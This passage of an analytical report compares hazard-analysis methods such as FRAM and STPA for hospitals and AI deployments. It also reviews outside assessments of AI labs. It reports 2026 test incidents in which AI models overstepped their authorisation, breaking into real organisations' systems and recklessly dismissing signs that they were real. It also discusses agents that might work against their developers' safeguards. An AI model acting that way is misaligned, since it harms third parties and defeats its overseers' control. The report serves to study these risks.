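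A METR study, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), gives an idea of what outsiders can learn. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed performance and staffing data, read employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees to find out whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. If faster improvement also means more frequent model changes, staff will have less time between them to recalibrate their safeguards, which would make the second pattern more likely.

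A FRAM analyst would also use surveys and interviews to learn about everyday work, so the study suggests that outsiders can gather such evidence. But METR studied the speed of research, not the quality of code review. Its access was restricted, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

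OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, partly studying how models behave when the company's own staff use them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the most important ones for a study of internal use.

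One of OpenAI's conditions would be especially awkward for a FRAM study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Clinicians told researchers that intensive care nurses sometimes gave drugs before the written order. Under a similar rule, the hospital could have kept that finding out of the published report unless the researchers had found other evidence for it.

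The assessments announced at OpenAI concern models, training, evaluations and monitors. None of the descriptions mentions a study of how engineers review an agent's code. Carlucci and colleagues suggest useful measurements for such a study, such as the number and age of permission exceptions, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the quality of a sample of reviews. They propose publishing only summaries and giving the full data to a designated auditor in confidence. An embedded assessor could be that auditor if the company agreed to a wider assignment.

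### Two assumptions that AI agents break

FRAM itself has two problems that better access would not solve. Hollnagel originally assumed that technology varies little. But an AI agent can give different answers to the same request, and Carlucci and colleagues describe its output as varying about as often and as widely as a person's, but at the speed and scale of a machine. They overrode the assumption, which is easy on paper because an analyst can assign any amount of variability to any function.

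Agents' variability is harder to predict than people's. An analyst knows roughly how people vary, for example that they make more mistakes when tired or rushed, but has less experience with agents. Agents can also vary together, because the same model may make the same mistake in a thousand sessions, which is less likely with a thousand different programmers.

FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best in imperfect conditions. FRAM would be much less useful if an agent deliberately worked against the company's safeguards, because the agent's ordinary behaviour would no longer be a guide to what it might do. All four patterns could occur with an agent that was trying to help, but ruling them out would not show that a company was safe from an agent that was working against its safeguards.

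STPA depends less on this assumption because analysts consider the worst case and can list an unsafe command without knowing the motive behind it. They would still need security experts to judge what a capable opponent could do. Apollo's work at OpenAI is directly relevant to the assumption because one of its aims is to find out whether models try to undermine their developers' controls during internal use.

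### The 2026 test incidents

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. A search of about 481 million records of model activity found no others of similar severity.

Although the models were carrying out an assigned hacking exercise, these incidents are not clean examples of harm without component failure, because the test environment did not meet its specification. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended.

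The models' own behaviour is another reason for caution. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a fuller investigation it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A developer that requires its models not to attack other people's systems would also call this a component failure. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task, so the behaviour was not strategic in the sense that causes problems for FRAM, though it was not simply an honest best effort either.

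None of the instructions identified the systems that the models were allowed to attack. In one incident, the model recognised its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. The attack resulted from the interaction of the open connection, the incomplete instructions and the shared name, though only the connection clearly departed from the specification.

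In a separate incident reported in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The environment was not misconfigured, but the model may itself have departed from its specification by exceeding its authorisation.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. When it built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. A model evaluation could therefore reveal the behaviour, but only after someone had thought of the situation that produced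 it. Anthropic has added an exercise of this kind to its pre-release tests and says other gaps probably remain.

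## How complete and repeatable the analyses are

Anthropic discovered a gap in its pre-release tests only after its models had broken into real systems. Hazard analyses have gaps too, and analysts may never learn of them if no accident follows. Anyone relying on an analysis would want to know how many of the important hazards it includes (its completeness) and whether a second team would have found the same ones (its repeatability). The evidence on both is thin, and much of it concerns hospital work without AI.

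### How much of FRAM the studies carry out

In *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare*, Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 68 peer-reviewed healthcare studies that used FRAM and published a diagram. They used a lenient test, counting a step as reported if the paper covered at least one of the checklist items for that step.

| What the study reported | Studies, out of 68 |
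|---|---|
| Scope (step 0) | 68 |
| Functions (step 1) | 68 |
| Variability of the functions (step 2) | 45 |
| Aggregation, or how variability combines (step 3) | 30 |
| Consequences, such as recommendations (step 4) | 28 |
| Something from each of steps 1 to 4 | 20 |

The other 23 studies did not discuss variability, which FRAM is mainly meant to analyse. Eight studies reached step 4 without reporting all the earlier steps.

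The studies that discussed variability defined it differently. Thirteen used the term for variation in one function that affects others, which is close to Hollnagel's meaning. Ten described variation within a function but not its effects, four used the term for differences in what people did, and another twelve used other definitions. Two papers can therefore both report that a ward's work is highly variable but be describing different things.

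Luijcks and colleagues point out that a team that only wants to understand a process can reasonably describe its functions and skip the later steps. The resulting description is useful, but it is not yet a hazard analysis.

Functional resonance is an effect of several functions varying together, so a study that stops before aggregation cannot have shown it. In the hypothetical hospital with the 180-minute limit, the times for each step looked the same whether 7% or 29% of patients got the drug late. Of the 68 studies, 21 described how combined variability could produce an unexpected outcome, which is weaker evidence than observing one.

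The studies' data sources also limit their findings. Interviews were the most common source, and only 29 studies included observation of the work. The other 39 may have modelled work as people describe it, which can differ from how they actually do it.

The review found little evidence about repeatability. In 18 studies, at least two authors analysed the data independently, and 14 studies reported that the authors had reached consensus. Only one study mentioned measuring agreement between coders, the people who sort interview passages into categories. Consensus is a sensible way to finish a model, but it leaves no record of how much the analysts disagreed at first.

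The diagrams contained 22.7 functions on average, with a standard deviation of 14.7. Much of that spread must come from differences in the work studied and the scope chosen. It is more worrying that analysts used the time aspect least, even in several studies that concluded time was important. Without that aspect, a diagram of the late drug could omit the 180-minute limit.

Only one of the 68 studies mentions AI in its title, and it is about using language models to help with the analysis. Furniss and colleagues' study of intensive care infusions, also among the 68, was part of the autonomous pump project but modelled nurses' work without the pump. A study of patients who deteriorate after emergency surgery proposed using machine learning to predict which patients would get worse. A few more of the studies may involve AI without mentioning it in their titles. The review is still much better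 evidence about how researchers use FRAM in hospitals than about how well it finds hazards in AI deployments.

### Computational and reflexive FRAM

Some of the inconsistency comes from different ideas of what a FRAM model is. In *Operationalising FRAM in Healthcare*, Sujan, Pickup and colleagues (2022) looked back at five of their own studies and distinguished two approaches.

In *computational FRAM*, analysts assume that they can describe a system fairly objectively, sometimes with numbers, so different analysts should produce largely similar models. In *reflexive FRAM*, the model is an interpretation of what staff say about their work. Different analysts can reasonably give different accounts, but each should explain how their assumptions shaped their account.

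A study of a neurosurgical unit in southern Europe used the computational approach. The analysts identified 64 functions and asked 15 staff how much each varied. They turned the answers into probability distributions and ran a simulation to find the couplings most likely to spread problems. The highest-ranked couplings involved communication, and the surgical team agreed on four moments to pause and coordinate.

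The study of deterioration after surgery at an English hospital was reflexive. The analysts relied mainly on 31 interviews and two workshops because the pandemic restricted access to the wards. They deliberately did not classify variation as good or bad. They suggested, among other things, more opportunities for informal discussion between departments, but acknowledged that such advice might be too general to implement directly.

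The reflexive approach suits a team that wants to understand how its members' jobs depend on each other, but it is a weaker basis for deciding whether an AI system is safe. If one analyst warns that a pump will withhold an urgent drug and another does not mention it, the hospital has to find out whether the warning is true rather than treat both analyses as equally valid. Computational FRAM makes such disagreements easier to see, but a simulation based on 15 people's estimates still reflects their opinions.

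Two of the five studies show how analysts try to check their models. One examined why Scottish dentists often do not apply a fluoride varnish that protects children's teeth. Two researchers independently assigned material from interviews, surveys and workshops to the model's 33 functions and agreed 84% of the time. That is good agreement for so many functions, but both researchers worked with the same data on one model, so it does not show that two separate teams would have drawn the same diagram.

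The other study looked at how two hospitals manage blood-thinning drugs before heart and chest surgery. The analysts stopped interviewing once three interviews in a row had revealed no new function. This is a practical rule, but a weak test of completeness. Suppose that each further interview had a 20% chance of revealing something new. The chance of three in a row revealing nothing would still be

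0.8³ ≈ 51%.

### What staff do with a finished model

*FRAM Analysis of Successful Hospital Discharge* (2026) tested whether FRAM helps staff put Safety-II into practice. The researchers used observations, interviews and group discussions to model how patients currently leave hospital, then discussed the model with healthcare professionals. This made the professionals more aware of how complicated the process was and how much they depended on each other, and they could also identify what worked and why.

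When they turned to improvements, however, they mostly tried to close the gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done and to limit variability. The researchers describe this as reverting to a "find and fix" approach. It neglects the other purpose of FRAM's final step, strengthening helpful variation.

The staff were not necessarily wrong, since hospitals probably should limit some of the variation in how they discharge patients. But the result shows that a FRAM diagram alone does not lead people to Safety-II recommendations. The researchers recommend having a moderator guide the discussion. This makes sense, but it gives analyses another way to differ, because two moderators could lead the same staff to different conclusions.

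A larger Dutch study had a similar but more mixed result. *Enhancing team process improvement through the implementation of the Functional Resonance Analysis* (van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner, 2026) used FRAM to study how staff on nine hospital wards check patients' medicines at discharge. Eight wards proposed or made changes, and three of these had put at least one into practice. Several changes were reminders, such as telling doctors to start the discharge procedure at least four hours ahead. But one participant appreciated that the aim was to adapt protocols to daily practice rather than the reverse.

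The researchers had planned to measure FRAM's effect on safety with a stepped-wedge trial, in which wards start at different times in random order and those still waiting serve as a comparison. The pandemic made this impossible, so wards joined when they were available, and the researchers did not determine whether FRAM had improved any safety indicator.

There is also little evidence that related tools benefit patients. The Resilient Health Care Society's *Abstract Book* (2026) summarises a systematic review of 16 tools for learning from work that goes well. Most of the studies examined whether the tools gave insight into everyday work and how they affected staff wellbeing, and few looked at patient outcomes.

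### Time and training

Data collection for the neurosurgery model took about two months and 320 person-hours, or

320 / 64 = 5

person-hours per function. van Dijk and colleagues interviewed 63 people and collected data over 17 months, partly because of the pandemic. Eight of the nine wards could not arrange a feedback meeting in the planned period, and only one filled in the action plan.

These demands matter more if a less demanding method would do. The researchers who studied fluoride varnish said it was unclear whether simply asking dentists what stopped them from using it would have led to similar recommendations. A controlled comparison could answer that, but they did not have one.

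Analysts also need training in more than how to draw the hexagons. Luijcks and colleagues suggest that healthcare staff may skip the later steps because they know less about resilience and variability, although nobody has tested this systematically for FRAM. A hospital that followed the discharge study's recommendation would also have to find a moderator who understands Safety-II.

The time these analyses take is a particular problem for AI. If a company replaces the model behind its coding agents every few months, an analysis that takes 17 months will be out of date by the time it is finished. The company could keep the parts about review and authority, which change more slowly, and redo only the functions that the new model affects, but it would still have to check that the old couplings hold.

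### Comparing methods on the same system

Applying two methods to one system seems the obvious way to find out which is more complete. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) carried out an FMEA of a collision avoidance system for cars and compared it with an earlier STPA of the same system from *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* (Sulaman, 2014). The two methods produced similar results.

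This conflicts with Leveson and Thomas's statement that STPA found many more scenarios than the older methods in every comparison. But the analysts were not independent, since Sulaman was the lead author of both studies. Knowledge from the STPA could have carried over into the FMEA and made the results more alike.

*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (2021) applied four methods to automatic emergency braking. One of them, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), uses guide words to prompt analysts to think of deviations from the design. The researchers evaluated the methods with a theory of why people accept and use technology. That can show which methods engineers would find practical, but a method that is easy to use can still miss a deadly hazard.

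According to *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, a paper on autonomous ships, the braking study concluded that every method has advantages and disadvantages. The paper also cites two comparisons for such ships, both of which concluded that STPA could cover the most important hazards. Another comparison, for mobile robots, found STPA superior to bow-tie analysis but recommended using both.

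These comparisons somewhat favour STPA for automated machines. They do not show how many real hazards each method misses, because the analysts had to judge which hazards were important. The pump project's comparison is also weakened because an analyst who uses several methods in turn can learn about the system from each one.

A better comparison would randomly assign separate teams to the methods and give them the same documents, time and access to staff. People who didn't know which team had written each item would then merge the duplicates. The overlap between the lists could give a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams had missed.

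Suppose that one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found about half of all the hazards there are, the total is

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The teams have found 50 hazards between them, so about ten remain. If only five hazards appeared on both lists, the same formula would give a total of 240, and the teams would have missed most of them.

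This estimate depends on the teams working independently. If the second team had read the first team's list, the overlap would grow and the analysis would look more complete than it was. Even independent teams tend to notice the same obvious hazards, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. The calculation also counts a delayed form and a fatal overdose equally, so it should be used alongside a judgement of severity.

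### Why a longer list may not be a better one

The number of items on a list depends partly on how finely the analysts divide them. One team might list "the drug arrives late" once, while another lists it separately for each of five departments that could cause the delay. The second list is longer and perhaps more useful to those departments, but it may contain no additional hazards.

A list of hazards can also be long because it includes many that will never happen. In a hypothetical comparison, one method produces a list of 200 distinct hazards and another produces a list of 60. Over the next five years, incidents reveal 12 hazards in the system.

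| | Longer list | Shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed | 200 | 60 |
| Listed hazards that appeared in incidents | 9 | 8 |
| Hazards in incidents that the list missed | 3 | 4 |
| Items examined for each hazard that appeared | 22 | 7.5 |

The longer list is slightly more complete, but staff have to examine nearly three times as many items for each hazard that appears. The extra work could still be worthwhile if the one additional hazard is deadly. Without the incident records, nobody could weigh this tradeoff, because the only known difference would be that one list has 200 items and the other has 60.

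Incident records have their own limits. A listed hazard may not have occurred because someone read the list and prevented it. It may also be rare. If a hazard leads to an incident once every ten years on average, the chance of seeing at least one in a two-year study is

1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%.

The absence of a predicted hazard from incident records is weak evidence that it was a false alarm. An incident that nobody predicted is much clearer evidence that the list of hazards was incomplete. Comparing an analysis with later incidents is therefore better for finding what the analysis missed than what it included unnecessarily.

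### Checking a model against events

Leon, Crowley and colleagues (2025) did part of such a check in *A new approach to identifying safety measures across transfers of care*. They used FRAM to model how people with type 2 diabetes get the right insulin when they enter and leave hospital in England. To see whether the model was complete, they randomly sampled 100 incident reports and chose ten that had the fullest accounts and covered different parts of the patient's journey.

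The ten reports led the team to add two functions, giving district nurses the authority to administer insulin and reviewing a referral in primary care, which brought the total to 59. Both take place outside hospital, whereas the team had done its 85 hours of observation inside one. This is useful because it suggests that the original model was weakest on work outside hospital.

The check was still limited. The team used past incidents selected for their detail instead of testing the model against all 100. Finding a missing function is also different from predicting a hazard. Neither of the added functions was among the 21 that the team later chose as targets for new safety measures.

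The Resilient Health Care Society abstracts include a much longer follow-up, at an emergency department in Tasmania. Before the department opened, analysts studied video recordings of simulated emergencies using FRAM and a tool for assessing hazards in buildings. They identified 45 hazards and made 18 recommendations. Ten years after it opened, researchers examined new simulations there.

The hospital had followed some of the recommendations, such as keeping basic equipment outside the treatment rooms. But it had not installed emergency exit buttons in the isolation rooms, and problems with restricted access remained. New hazards had also appeared, including overcrowding and changes to the work during the pandemic. The follow-up shows that an early analysis can identify conditions that persist for years, but also that the analysis will become outdated. Because both rounds used simulations,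 the study does not show how often the hazards harmed patients.

Earlier checks also had mixed results. The FMEA teams that Shebl's group studied had not listed nine of the 22 incidents examined later, and the overtaking model from Grabbe's group had limited success predicting how drivers would behave. Neither check concerned a hazard created by AI.

The analyses of AI systems by De Kerf, Rismani, Hagiwara and Carlucci and their colleagues predict hazards, but none compares those hazards with incidents after deployment, and none had a second team repeat the whole analysis separately. De Kerf's eight centres scored the same failure modes separately, but they started from a shared template. The Dublin study of radiotherapy staff comes closest to testing a prediction about AI, since it found that people often did not recognise the model's systematic errors, but it was not designed to test a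 hazard list.

Before switching on an AI system, a hospital could cheaply start such a test by storing a dated copy of the hazard list and deciding which kinds of incident would count as a match. After a year, people who had not written the list could compare it with incident reports and a sample of ordinary cases. The ordinary cases would matter because staff do not report every problem and may not recognise one caused by several small delays.

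### Language models as FRAM assistants

Language models could make these analyses faster and cheaper. Sujan, Slater and Crumpton, in *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, tried two that were freely available at the time. They used Google Bard to analyse emergency CT scanning at an English hospital, and ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 to analyse how aircraft move on the ground at an airport.

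Bard first produced eight functions, from requesting a scan to reporting the result. They were plausible, but none covered moving the patient from the emergency department to the scanner. When an analyst pointed this out, Bard added three functions, including assigning a porter. The analyst noticed the gap because one of the researchers knew the hospital process.

| What Bard produced | What needed correction |
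|---|---|
| Functions | No patient transfer until the analyst asked for it |
| Aspects and couplings | Many "orphans", aspects that no other function supplied or used; a considerable number remained after a request to remove them |
| Variability | Mostly errors and departures from protocol, with little on the trade-offs staff make |
| Recommendations | Mostly clearer protocols and closer monitoring; a request for resilience engineering advice produced general statements |

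The missing trade-offs are the most serious problem for FRAM. For example, a radiologist has to choose between assessing new requests and finishing reports on earlier scans, so an urgent request may wait while the radiologist concentrates on a difficult case. Bard's analysis included misjudged urgency and unclear communication, but not this trade-off between two legitimate tasks.

Asking Bard to criticise its own work helped somewhat. When told to respond as an experienced radiographer, it pointed out that staffing fluctuates, that scheduling is less orderly than in the model, and that some patients are anxious or have trouble moving. When told to respond as an independent safety expert, it recommended root cause analysis, a traditional approach. The researchers suggest this may be because much more has been published about traditional safety methods.

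ChatGPT produced 14 functions for the airport and four safety issues, with conventional remedies. The researchers had little experience of air traffic control, so they were less able to notice what was missing. They warn that analysts who don't know the field need to get that knowledge from someone else, or they may miss gaps.

The study was exploratory and did not measure accuracy. Each model analysed only one of the two cases, and the researchers did not compare the results with a human team's analysis. Both models are long out of date. A current model would probably produce a more complete first draft and could check a diagram for orphans automatically.

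More recent work still reports a weakness on context. The Resilient Health Care Society abstracts describe a proposed Japanese training programme in which patient safety specialists use a language model to build a FRAM model from a published accident investigation. The language model suggests functions, couplings and possible variability, which the specialists discuss and correct. In an exploratory trial, the language model helped build the FRAM model and found logical gaps in the improvements the investigation proposed, but it was less able to identify broader organisational causes.

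Part of this weakness comes from the information the model receives. A language model given only official documents has no evidence that nurses on a particular ward start urgent drugs before the written order. It might suggest the possibility because researchers have published examples, but those examples don't show what happens on that ward. Adding interview transcripts, observation notes and computer logs would help more than prompting the model to analyse the protocol in greater depth.

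Language models could also make analyses look more repeatable than they are. Two teams that start from the same model's draft will probably produce similar diagrams, and both may overlook whatever the draft left out. Their hazard lists would then overlap heavily because of the shared draft, and an estimate of the remaining hazards based on that overlap would be too low. Teams could reduce this risk by interviewing staff and writing their own list before asking a language model what they had missed.
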